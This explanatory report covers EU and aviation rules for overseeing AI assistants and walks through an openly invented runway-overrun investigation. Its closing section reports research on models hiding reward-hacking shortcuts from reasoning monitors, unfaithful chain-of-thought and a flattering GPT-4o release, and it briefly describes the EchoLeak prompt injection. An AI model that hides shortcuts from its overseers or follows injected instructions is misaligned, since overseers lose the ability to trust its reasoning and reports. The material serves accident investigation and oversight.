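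Both investigations had a fixed rule to judge against, at least in hindsight. Crews should always obey a TCAS advisory, and drivers should always watch the road with BlueCruise on. Neither rule suits an AI assistant that ranks airports or suggests a diagnosis. Always obeying works for TCAS because it does one narrow job and the crew has no better information in the seconds available. A crew choosing an airport may well have information the assistant lacks, such as a radioed braking report. Checking every output, however, would use up the time the assistant is supposed to save. Unless an employer has told operators beforehand which outputs to check, and how, an investigator who cites "overreliance" after an accident will be applying a standard the operators were never given.

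## What European rules require

European law partly provides such a standard for operators. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires organisations that use "high-risk" AI systems to have trained people oversee them. It also requires developers to build systems that record their own operation, a duty the NTSB found carmakers did not have. But these duties do not cover every setting, and the main ones do not apply until December 2027.

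The Act divides most duties between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it at work. When an emergency service buys software to monitor its calls, the software company is the provider and the service, not the call-taker, is the deployer.

### Which settings the AI Act reaches

| Setting | Position under the AI Act | Main duties apply from |
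|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls and dispatch | High-risk (Annex III, point 5) | 2 December 2027 |
| Nuclear and other power plants | High-risk if the AI is a safety component (Annex III, point 2) | 2 December 2027 |
| Cockpits and air traffic control | Mostly outside the Act, but EU aviation rules must take its requirements into account | No date yet |
| Armed forces | Exempt if the use is exclusively military (Article 2(3)) | Never |

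The emergency entry is the clearest. It covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for sending ambulances, so it applies to both Copenhagen's cardiac arrest software and the Swedish tool for ranking patients.

The entry for power plants depends on the definition of a safety component, which the EU narrowed this summer. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. According to the recitals, which explain the articles, a system meant solely for user assistance, efficiency or convenience has no safety function. The provider determines the intended purpose, so the provider of a fault-diagnosis tool could call it user assistance and argue that the Act's duties do not apply. A regulator could reply that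 the tool's failure would endanger people, because a crew that acts on a wrong diagnosis may cool the reactor too little. The regulator seems to have the better argument if the tool advises on live faults, and the provider seems to have it if the tool only searches old documents.

Article 6(3) also exempts a system on the Annex III list from being classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural or preparatory task. A company that sells software for summarising emergency calls might claim this exemption, although a wrong summary can mislead the ambulance crew. The provider has to document its assessment and register the system, and national authorities can ask to see the documentation.

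The AI Act's military exemption depends on how a system is used. If a company sells the same software to an army and to a civilian rescue service, the Act can apply to the sale to the rescue service. For purely military AI, any duty to keep logs has to come from national rules or the purchase contract.

### Logs, oversight and incident reports

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and allow the provider and the deployer to monitor the system. The article lists what to record only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. That list includes when each use started and ended and who checked the result. The provider of a system for emergency calls could plausibly comply by logging the time and probability of each alert, without recording whether the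 call-taker then asked if the patient was conscious and breathing. This information is missing for the 22 cardiac arrests that Copenhagen's call-takers did not recognise despite an alert. A technical standard could require systems to record it, but the standards are behind schedule.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The provider must also supply the system in a way that enables overseers to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls "automation bias", particularly when the system makes recommendations. Awareness may not be enough, since the Swedish dispatchers could see when the software was unsure and still followed it almost as often. Article 14 does not explicitly require anyone to measure how often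 operators accept a wrong output, which would be a better test of whether oversight works.

Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor the system. An employer must also tell affected workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work, but this article does not require the employer to consult them.

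Article 4 separately requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. This duty already applies and is not limited to high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council weakened it this summer, so organisations no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. Investigators therefore have a less definite standard for judging whether an employer had prepared its operators.

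Under Articles 19 and 26(6) of the EU AI Act, the provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. After an air crash, investigators would secure the data within days, but a missed cardiac arrest may come to light only when the family complains. If they complain after eight months, the emergency service may already have deleted the log. It could argue that six months was enough, and data protection law gives it a reason to delete early. A service that wants to learn from complaints should keep its logs for at least as long as people can complain.

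Storage cost is a poor reason to keep less data. If an average call lasts three minutes and the software writes 100 bytes every second, the logs of all 226,130 calls in the Copenhagen trial would take up about 4 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Recordings of the calls would take more space and need stronger privacy protection.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority, which checks that products comply with the law. They must report as soon as they establish a causal link between the AI and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than these limits:

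| Serious incident | Latest report after the provider or deployer becomes aware of it |
|---|---|
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the authorities. The provider must investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is valuable for a post-event review because a company's natural response to a fatal error is to fix the software, which could destroy the version that made the error.

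The definition of a serious incident is weak because it requires an AI system's failure to lead "directly or indirectly" to harm, which can be hard to establish. Suppose the software gives no alert during a cardiac arrest, the call-taker misses it too, and the patient dies. The call-taker might have missed it without the software, and the patient might have died anyway. In the Copenhagen trial the software missed about 165 of 1,110 arrests, or roughly ten a month. If every miss counted, reports from one city could overwhelm the authority, but if none did, it might never learn that the software does badly when callers struggle with the language. Regular totals of misses would be more useful than individual reports, and providers could supply them from the monitoring that Article 72 requires after sale.

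The provider also investigates its own product. The authority can check the provider's investigation, but the Act, unlike Annex 13 for aviation, creates no independent body whose sole aim is to prevent future accidents.

### When the duties start

The high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, and the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The National Law Review warns companies not to treat the delay as a general pause, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act's general application date did not move.

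Article 73, on incident reporting, has formally applied since August because it is outside the chapter that the EU delayed. However, it applies to providers of high-risk systems, and the article that defines "high-risk" is among those delayed, so Article 73 will probably have little effect on emergency services or power plants before December 2027.

Systems already on the market have even longer to comply. According to the recitals, a provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. A company that launches a call-listening product in November 2027 could therefore sell it across Europe for years without the required logs. It would also have a reason not to improve the product, because a better version might have to comply in full. For systems meant for public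 authorities, which would include many emergency services, the 2024 text set a final deadline of 2 August 2030. By then Copenhagen's software will have been in routine use for almost ten years.

### EASA's proposal for aviation

The AI Act leaves most of its requirements for aviation products to aviation law, and its Article 108 amends that law to bring them in. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* reproduces the wording, under which the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2 "shall be taken into account" when the Commission adopts rules on AI safety components. That section includes the articles on logging and human oversight, but not Article 19 on keeping logs or Article 73 on incidents. The same amendment is stricter for machinery, since the new machinery rules must also reflect Articles 19 and 73.

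This omission matters less in aviation than elsewhere, because airlines and air traffic services already have to report safety occurrences, and large aircraft carry flight recorders. But those recorders were not designed to record what information an AI assistant had or why it ranked one airport above another.

EASA proposed rules to close that gap on 10 November 2025. The document, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, known as DS.AI, along with ways of complying with them. It covers Levels 1 and 2 of EASA's scale. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a website about drone rules, summarises the main paragraphs:

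- DS.AI.010 sets the scope. It leaves out systems whose failure could be catastrophic, systems that go on learning in service, and hybrid AI with a high impact on safety.
- DS.AI.040 requires organisations to define how they will comply and to document it, including their risk assessments and human oversight.
- DS.AI.130 requires a risk assessment that combines the severity of a hazard, from H1 (deaths) to H5 (no effect), with its likelihood. The result determines how much assurance the developer has to provide.
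- DS.AI.170 covers people's work with the system, including explanations, shared situation awareness, the allocation of tasks and the handling of errors.

In the risk assessment, "extremely improbable" means less than once in a billion hours of operation. Under the rule applied earlier to the air traffic simulations, a developer relying on testing alone would need three billion hours without a failure to show this. The evidence therefore has to come largely from how the developer built and checked the system. Leaving out catastrophic hazards avoids the hardest cases for now.

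The proposal also leaves out much of what researchers are now trying in cockpits. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, it covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning, and EASA will add generative AI later. The specifications would therefore not yet cover Stanford's copilot, which searches manuals and writes its answers with a language model.

**Explanations for the operator.** EASA distinguishes between explanations for developers, for end users during operations, and for the organisation afterwards, as *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) describes. DS.AI.170 would require the assistant to make clear to the end user why it recommends something. In the fog example from the start, the crew should be able to see that passengers' connections were partly why the assistant ranked the third airport first.

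EASA based the proposal on its 2024 concept paper, which is more specific. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), a study of AI agents in a digital copy of British airspace, notes that the guidance calls for information about the system's goals and for valid explanations. Valid explanations are hard to get from language models, as Argonne's thermometer test showed.

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that organisations will have to define performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records for oversight and investigations. Under the concept paper, logs should be complete, easy to retrieve and detailed enough to identify deviations. Investigators will also need the assistant's exchanges with the operator, because a log of deviations can be empty even after an accident, as it would have been at Überlingen, where TCAS worked as designed.

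The ban on AI systems learning while in service also helps investigators. Developers would have to train updates offline and introduce them through a documented process, so an investigator could establish which version was running at the time of an incident.

**Tasks and communication.** Task allocation matters little at Level 1 and most at Level 2B, where the division of tasks can change during operations and the system has to make each change obvious. The early DIRC display would probably not meet this requirement, because controllers could overlook an aircraft that the system had returned to them. Shared awareness also implies two-way communication, so an assistant needs a way to receive what the crew has heard by radio.

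The European Cockpit Association, the pilots' group, told Halldale that regulators should avoid rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority. Level 2B roughly gives it that authority. The dispute may have no practical effect for a while. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told the same magazine that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035.

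### Where the proposal stands

The consultation was meant to last three months, but EASA's consultation list shows that it ran for four, until 10 March 2026. EASA does not seem to have published its response to the comments or adopted the specifications, which it still described as a proposal in September.

EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect the general specifications to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the work, lists 17 sets of rules to amend, from aircrew licensing to ground handling. The proposal does not appear to have come out yet. It was not among the recent entries on the consultation list in July, and EASA's September overview of its AI work did not mention it.

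Without the second step, the specifications would describe trustworthy AI without obliging airlines or air traffic services to use it. Regulators can meanwhile set special conditions for individual designs. The CAA's *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, from a British consultation, justifies one such condition on the grounds that the current certification specifications for small aircraft do not adequately cover machine learning.

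### Who carries which duty

| | Emergency call centre, under the AI Act | Aviation, under existing rules and EASA's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Builds in logs and means of oversight, keeps the logs it controls, reports and investigates serious incidents | Would have to assess risks, provide explanations and document changes |
| Operating company | Trains and authorises overseers, monitors the system, keeps logs, passes on incidents | Already reports safety occurrences; would have to monitor the AI and keep traceable records |
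| Individual operator | Has no direct duty under the Act, but must follow the employer's rules | Already has to report certain occurrences, normally within 72 hours (Regulation (EU) No 376/2014) |

The individual operator's position is the least settled. Article 14 lets people override a high-risk system in any situation, but the Act does not protect someone who wrongly overrides the system or reasonably follows its bad advice. National courts and employers will decide those cases, so pilots and call-takers can still be blamed for either choice.

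Responsibility for records can also be split between companies. Suppose a call centre buys an assistant from a small firm, and the assistant sends the text of each call to a language model run by a larger company. The Act requires the firm and the call centre to keep the logs they control, but the most useful record may be on the larger company's servers. The call centre would need to secure access to that record in the purchase contract, because the companies may have opposing interests after a death.

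### The objection about cost

Companies objected that the AI Act's high-risk rules were too costly, and EU lawmakers partly agreed. In the recitals of the July amendment, they wrote that the burden was heavier than expected because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare. This is a reasonable concern, since a company that designs a product before the standards exist may have to redesign it. But it makes a stronger case for delaying formal assessments than for delaying basic logs, which are cheap to store and which developers need anyway to find faults.

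For aviation, 120magl lists initial compliance costs and immature assurance methods among the proposal's difficulties. EASA's general answer to concerns about burden is proportionality. Its September paper argued that the effort should match the risk and how much people rely on the system, and that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that, at the launch, EASA also promised room for experiments in lower-risk areas.

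This relief is a sensible way to save money if staff actually verify the output, but the cockpit calculation gives reason to doubt that they do when rushed. A company that claims the relief should have to show from its records how often staff check the output and how many deliberately inserted errors they catch.

### The American contrast

The United States appears to have no general federal law that requires developers and users of high-risk AI to keep logs, guard against automation bias and report serious incidents. Such duties come from sector-specific rules and contracts, and the White House memorandum on "high-impact" AI covers only federal agencies. *Does EASA's AI Initiative require immediate FAA Response*, by the American aviation consultancy JDA Solutions, urged FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford to respond to EASA's proposal with FAA action.

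In aviation, the practical difference is still small. House Democrats had to ask the FAA whether anyone logs which of SMART's recommendations staff accept or override. A European air traffic service that launched a similar planning tool today would have to meet the existing rules on equipment and changes, but no AI-specific rule in force would require it to keep such a log either.

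## Reconstructing an AI assistant's part in an accident

An airline may keep a log of its assistant's advice even if no rule requires one. After an accident, investigators have to work out what the log can prove. To show how they could do this, this section continues the hypothetical flight that met fog at its destination, which now ends in an accident. Airport B is the nearest alternative, and airport C is the assistant's first choice. All the times, distances and test results are invented.

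| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:20 | Airport C reports a wet runway with good braking. |
| 15:50 | After heavy rain, C reports standing water and poor braking. |
| 15:54 | The crew ask the assistant where to divert. It ranks C first and shows 600 metres of runway to spare. |
| 15:57 | The first officer mentions the poor braking at B. The captain chooses C. |
| 16:14 | The controller at C reads out the newer runway report. Nobody recalculates the landing distance. |
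| 16:26 | The aircraft touches down 200 metres late and stops 150 metres past the end of the runway. Nine people are hurt. |

The runway at C is 2,450 metres long. With good braking the aircraft needed 1,850 metres, which left the 600-metre margin shown on the screen. In standing water it needed 2,400 metres, and the late touchdown raised that to 2,600. The late touchdown would still have left 400 metres if braking had been good, and the crew would have stopped 50 metres short of the end in standing water if they had touched down at the planned spot.

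A report that ended there, with a late touchdown on a flooded runway as the cause, would be accurate but would not explain why the crew expected 600 metres to spare.

### Securing the records

The flight recorders capture the cockpit conversation and the aircraft's movements. The airline, the software vendor and the company that runs the language model may each hold part of the assistant's records, so investigators should immediately ask all three not to delete or change anything.

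Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list the information that investigators of AI incidents need. They want developers to keep complete logs of the model and of the scaffolding, the code around a model that assembles its input, calls other tools and formats its answers. For this flight, the list would look roughly like this:

| Record | What to preserve | What it can settle |
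|---|---|---|
| Model and settings | Exact version, temperature (how much chance enters the choice of words) and random seed | Whether anyone can run the same system again |
| Instructions | The vendor's standing instructions and the crew's question, word for word | Whether the vendor told the assistant to favour connections |
| Inputs | Fuel, weight, position and both runway reports, with arrival times | Whether the newer report had arrived by 15:54 |
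| Retrieved documents | The passages the model received, in their original order | Whether an outdated manual or notice played a part |
| Tools | Version, inputs and result of the landing-distance calculator | Whether the arithmetic was wrong or only the figures that went into it |
| Outputs | The full answer and any written reasoning | What the assistant recommended, and on what stated grounds |
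| Screen | Every page the crew saw, with times and taps | Whether the crew could see how old the runway report was |
| Changes | Updates to the model, instructions and software | Whether a recent update introduced the fault |

The row for the screen covers more than Ezell and colleagues' list, which includes the results that software returns to a user but not how a display arranges them or which pages the user opens. An investigator of a cockpit accident needs both, because a warning on a page that nobody opened did not reach the crew.

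Some of these records may be deleted within weeks. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI would agree to keep nothing for approved customers. An airline with such an agreement would have to store its own copies. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping records longer wherever incidents could be severe, even before one has happened.

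An experiment in Bristol shows how much a gap in the data can matter. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) had volunteers act out a warehouse accident. One of them, "Paul", wore a powered suit that helps with lifting. The suit had an "ethical black box", a robot's version of a flight data recorder, which saved 12 readings a second. Two volunteer investigators, who knew only what type of robot was involved, then interviewed everyone.

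Paul had scuffled with a colleague, who accused him of using the suit's strength to push. Paul denied it. The log showed no arm movement at the time, but an unplanned fault had kept the muscle sensors' data out of the recording, so the investigators had low confidence in their finding. Later Paul dropped a box on his face. His manager suspected that he had been too upset to control the suit. The log showed every reading falling to zero at that moment, so the investigators concluded with high confidence that the suit had lost power. Without the log, the manager's theory might well have gone into the report.

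The experiment was a single staged event with a scripted power cut. It tested the investigation process and could not show how often recorders settle real disputes. But it supports stating a separate confidence level for each finding.

### What each person knew

Investigators next work out who had which information when the captain chose C. They should interview the pilots before showing them the assistant's log, since people who have seen a record find it hard to separate what they remember from what they saw in it.

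| | Information at 15:57 | What they passed on | Assumed state of C's runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Both reports from C | C first, with 600 metres to spare | Wet, good braking (the figure in its calculation) |
| Captain | The assistant's first page and the braking report from B | The decision to fly to C | Wet, with plenty of room |
| First officer | The same | The braking report from B | Wet, with plenty of room |
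| Controller at C | The newer report | That report, at 16:14 | Standing water |

The two pilots had the same understanding of the situation, but it was wrong. The captain said in his interview that he assumed the assistant used the latest report. The first officer thought the captain had opened the details page, which gave the report's time as 15:20, but the record of taps shows that neither pilot opened it.

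The voice recording contains another missed chance. When the controller read out "standing water, braking poor", the first officer answered "copied, wet". He had expected a wet runway and apparently took the report to describe one. The controller didn't correct him. The report was already 24 minutes old, so the controller assumed that the crew had allowed for the water.

Investigators also need to know which alternatives the crew saw. Airport D was further away but within reach, and it had a dry runway, though most passengers would have missed their connections if the plane had landed there. The assistant had ranked D second, but the ranking was on a page the crew never opened. So it would be wrong to write that the pilots preferred C to D. They compared C with B, where they knew the braking was poor, and C looked better.

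### From possible causes to tests

So far the log shows that the assistant had the newer report and used the older one, but not why. Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an AI incident into three groups. System factors come from how developers trained and built the product. Contextual factors lie in the task, the tools and the information available at the time. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the AI handled the task, which they divide into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and carrying out an action. They stress that these terms describe behaviour and do not imply a human-like mind.

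For this flight, each type of error would need a different repair. An observation error would mean that the newer report had too little influence on the output. An understanding error would mean that the model treated the older report as current. A decision error would mean that it gave the passengers' connections too much weight.

Public information is seldom enough to choose between such explanations. Ezell and colleagues applied their scheme to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by hiding instructions in an email. Without the logs and the model's reasoning, they could not tell whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from a user's request, or had recognised the difference and followed the hidden instructions anyway. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes AI incident analysis as nascent,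 so an aviation investigator would find few worked examples to follow.

### Replay

Replay means running the same version of the AI again on the recorded inputs. The investigators run the model 200 times with exactly what it received at 15:54, including the order of the documents and the calculator's replies. Before the first run, they write down what counts as the bad advice, here ranking C first with 600 metres to spare, because they might otherwise stretch the definition once they see the results.

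The model gives the bad advice in 14 of the 200 reruns, or 7%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 11%. In the other 186, it uses the newer report and ranks D first.

The 7% is the assistant's error rate in this situation only. If the airline's flights receive two conflicting runway reports 50 times a year, the assistant would give bad advice three or four times (50 × 0.07 = 3.5). Most of those flights would land safely, so nobody would notice the bad advice without searching the logs.

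The rate also helps explain how the fault got through testing. A vendor who tried this situation once would have had a 7% chance of seeing the error. With three tries, the number AeroCopilotBench used for each task, the chance would have been about one in five. The vendor would have needed 42 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

The investigators then change one thing at a time.

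| Change to the recorded inputs | Bad advice in 200 reruns |
|---|---|
| None | 14 |
| Remove the older report | 0 |
| Put the newer report first | 2 |
| Remove the passengers' connections | 15 |

Without the older report the error disappears, so the model did not invent the 600 metres. Putting the newer report first almost removes the error, which suggests that the order of the documents affects how much influence each one has. The connections make no measurable difference to this error, though they looked suspicious and a reviewer relying on intuition could easily have named them as the cause.

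If none of the 200 reruns had repeated the advice, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5% (three divided by 200), so the crew might have received a rare output. Alternatively, the replay might differ from the event because the log missed something, such as an earlier question from the crew that was still in the model's input. Investigators should rule out an incomplete log before concluding that the output was rare. They should also vary the random seed, because using the recorded seed every time may reproduce the same answer 200 times, which would confirm the log but not show how often the error occurs.

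### If the vendor has updated the model

Suppose the vendor installed a new version a week after the accident and deleted the old one. The new version gives the bad advice in two of 200 reruns, and the vendor presents this as evidence that the assistant was reliable.

The result is useful for deciding whether other crews can keep using the assistant, although the true rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 3.6%. It is not evidence about the version used on the flight, because an update can remove an error or introduce one, and the developer may not know which change was responsible. Ezell and colleagues note that in April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users too much. OpenAI said that several changes, each of which had looked like an improvement, may have combined to cause the problem.

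The product's name is little help either. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that the "same" AI agent can behave differently over time if somebody changes its model, instructions or tools, or if it stores new information about its user. Investigators need the versions of the model, instructions and tools in use at 15:54, and any stored memory as it was then.

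If the old version still exists, investigators can ask the vendor for supervised access to it. Ezell and colleagues suggest on-site access programmes for serious cases, and cite the British and American government institutes that tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. Vendors may object that this exposes trade secrets, but an investigator who only needs to rerun the model doesn't have to see its internal parameters.

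If the old version is gone, investigators could instead search the airline's logs from the preceding months for cases in which that version received two conflicting runway reports. If it used the older report in three of 40 cases, the rate would be 7.5%, though with an interval from roughly 3% to 20% and no control over other conditions. If no such logs exist, the accident report should list the rate as unknown rather than use the vendor's figure for the new version.

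### Would the aircraft have overrun anyway?

Replay shows how often the assistant gives the bad advice, but not whether the advice changed the outcome. Without it, the crew might have flown to C anyway, or overrun the runway at B.

The investigators therefore put 100 crews through the same evening in a simulator. A random draw gives half of them the bad advice and leaves the other half to decide without an assistant. Of the 50 crews with the advice, 15 overrun (30%). Of the 50 without it, six do (12%). Statisticians call the quantity the investigators want the probability of necessity, the chance that a crew who overran with the advice would not have overrun without it:

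(0.30 − 0.12) / 0.30 = 0.6

Of every 30 crews that overran with the advice, 12 would have overrun without it and 18 would not have. This calculation depends on two assumptions.

**The advice and no-advice groups must be alike.** A random draw makes them alike on average. Records from ordinary flights don't ensure this, because crews may use the assistant mostly when they are tired or the weather is bad. Those crews would overrun more often even if the advice had no effect. Investigators can compare the groups' experience and rest to check whether the draw happened to split the crews unevenly. They should also count every crew in its assigned group. If they dropped the crews who ignored the advice, they would be comparing the most trusting crews with the whole no-advice group.

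**The second assumption is that the advice never prevents an overrun.** This is doubtful here because some crews without an assistant choose B, where the braking is poor, and the bad advice steers crews away from it. Investigators can't test the assumption directly, since no crew can meet the same emergency twice without remembering it, but they can look at where the six crews without advice overran. Suppose four did so at C and two at B. If both crews at B would have stopped safely at C, then only 8% of crews would overrun both with and without the advice, and the probability of necessity rises to 0.73 ((0.30 − 0.08) / 0.30). So when the advice prevents some overruns, 0.6 underestimates the share of overruns following the advice that would not have happened without it.

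Sampling error is a bigger problem. With 50 crews in each group, the 95% interval for the estimate of 0.6 runs from about 0.05 to 0.83. Ten times as many crews would narrow it to roughly 0.48 to 0.70, but no investigator will get 1,000 crews into a simulator. Even 100 would take an enormous effort for an accident in which nobody died. A smaller trial could still show how crews handle the advice and when they catch the error, though calculating a probability from it would be a mistake.

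The answer also depends on what "without the advice" means. Suppose a third group of 50 crews receives the correct recommendation, D, and two of them overrun (4%). Compared with correct advice, the probability that the bad advice was necessary for the overrun is 0.87 ((0.30 − 0.04) / 0.30). The vendor will probably prefer the comparison with no assistant, while a lawyer for the injured passengers will probably prefer the comparison with a working one. A safety investigator has good reason to report both, because the first helps in deciding whether to have an assistant at all and the second shows how much could be gained by repairing it.

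These figures are not shares of responsibility, because an accident can have several necessary factors, each with a probability close to 1. The stopping distances show that the late touchdown was necessary too, and so was the rain. Publishing a figure of 0.6 also carries a legal risk, since many civil courts ask whether something was more likely than not, and 0.6 seems to pass that test. Investigators who publish the number should publish its interval next to it.

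Lastly, the crew's own behaviour can strengthen or weaken the estimate. The voice recording shows that the captain was leaning towards B until the assistant's answer came up, which is evidence that the advice changed the decision. If he had already said he wanted to go to C, the advice would have mattered much less, whatever other crews did in the simulator.

### Judging the crew without knowing the ending

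The 15:20 on the details page looks like an obvious warning to someone who knows that the aircraft overran. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome does little to remove the bias.

The investigators can measure hindsight bias. They show 40 pilots who have not heard of the accident the same screens and radio messages up to 15:57. Half learn that the aircraft overran, and half learn nothing about the landing. Sixteen of the 20 who know the ending think the crew should have opened the details page, compared with seven of the 20 who don't. The second figure is the fairer standard for judging the crew. About a third of pilots would probably still have expected a check, so the crew's omission belongs in the report as a common lapse that the display made more likely.

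Simulator crews have a similar advantage if they know what the trial is about, because a crew who expect bad advice will look for it. The trainers should hide the scenario among ordinary exercises, and the controller's message about standing water should come at the same point as on the flight.

Hindsight can distort the view of the AI too. The investigators are looking at this output because an accident followed it, and they could easily mistake it for typical, although 93% of the reruns were correct. The replay and simulator results together give the overall overrun rate. With the assistant, crews in this situation receive bad advice 7% of the time and overrun in 30% of those cases, and receive good advice 93% of the time and overrun in 4% of those. Overall, 5.8% overrun (0.07 × 0.30 + 0.93 × 0.04), compared with 12% without an assistant. The assistant therefore roughly halves the risk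 in the situation where it contributed to an accident. An airline that switched it off in response would probably have more overruns, whereas repairing the fault could bring the rate down to 4%.

### Why the assistant's own account is weak evidence

If an investigator asks the assistant why it chose C, its explanation may be wrong. The assistant produces the explanation in a new run, from the text available to it, and has no stored memory of the calculations behind the original answer. It might say that it gave priority to the passengers' connections, which is plausible and fits what everyone suspected, but in the replay the error was just as common with the connections removed.

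Reasoning that a model writes before it answers is better evidence, because those words become part of the input for what follows, though they may still leave out a great deal. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale* describes a thought experiment from researchers at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. Someone solving a problem at a blackboard loses their memory every ten seconds and may write down one word before each loss. The words help them reach the solution, but the thinking done in between is not recorded. A language model likewise performs many calculations for every word it writes.

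*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) was more hopeful about machine records, arguing that a black box which stored a robot's internal ethical reasoning would let an investigator discover exactly why the robot had made a wrong decision. That can work if the robot follows explicit rules, because the stored states are then the actual steps of the decision. A language model's written reasoning looks similar, but it can differ from the process that produced the model's decision.

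In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. An explanation can leave out a hint without being false. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports later work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who found that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that did not mention the hint counted as faithful by other measures.

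Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from Argon and every other released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. A shortcut here means earning a high score without really doing the task. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant.

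An accident investigator should therefore ask the developer whether any part of training rewarded or penalised the assistant's written reasoning, usually called its chain of thought (CoT). This has happened by accident in some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's training. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, it affected about 8% of training episodes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI argued that it had not made its models' reasoning less useful for monitoring, and an outside reviewer mostly agreed in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. If the developer answers yes, the investigator should treat the reasoning with caution, but it is not worthless.

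Investigators may also have less written reasoning to examine in future. *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, from Understanding AI, reports that OpenAI recently changed the design of its models so that they can compute for longer before writing each piece of reasoning. This seems to make the models more capable, but they may write down less of the reasoning behind their answers.

A convincing explanation can make a review worse. Exame describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model checked another's records for violations. The checker missed 19% of the violations when it had only the log of actions, and 51% when it also had the full written reasoning. OpenAI has not published the number of records or a reason for the worse result, and the reasoning helped in other researchers' tests. Human investigators may also react differently from a model. Still, they can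 easily form a view from the inputs and actions before reading the explanation.

The assistant's account is most useful as a source of ideas to test. For the invented flight, the reasoning logged at 15:54 included the statement that the "latest report" gave good braking. The investigators can correct that sentence and let the model continue. If it then ranks D first, the sentence probably influenced the answer. They can also ask whether C is safer than D and, in a separate run on the same data, whether D is safer than C. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) describes models that answered yes to both versions of such a question, with a coherent argument each time. This happened at rates of up to 13%, but in only 0.04% of cases with Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. If the assistant answers yes both times, the investigators should disregard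 both arguments.

### Writing the findings

It is safer to record what happened, in which version of which system, and how the investigators know than to write "the AI misled the crew" or "the crew failed to verify the output". Both of those sentences make a culprit the grammatical subject, and they would be as little use here as in a nuclear plant's condition reports.

For the invented accident, the findings could read as follows:

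1. At 15:54 the assistant ranked airport C first. Its landing-distance calculation used the 15:20 runway report, although its inputs included the 15:50 report. *High confidence, from the logs.*
2. The same version did this in 14 of 200 reruns, and in two of 200 when the newer report came first. The vendor had tested conflicting reports only once. *High confidence, from replay and the vendor's test records.*
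3. The first page of the display showed 600 metres to spare but not the age of the runway report. The airline had not told crews when to open the details page. *High confidence, from the screen record and training documents.*
4. The controller read out the newer report at 16:14. The first officer's reply left out the standing water, the controller did not correct it, and the crew did not recalculate. *High confidence, from the voice recording.*
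5. The aircraft touched down 200 metres late. On a runway in the condition the assistant had assumed, it would have stopped 400 metres before the end. *High confidence, from the flight data.*
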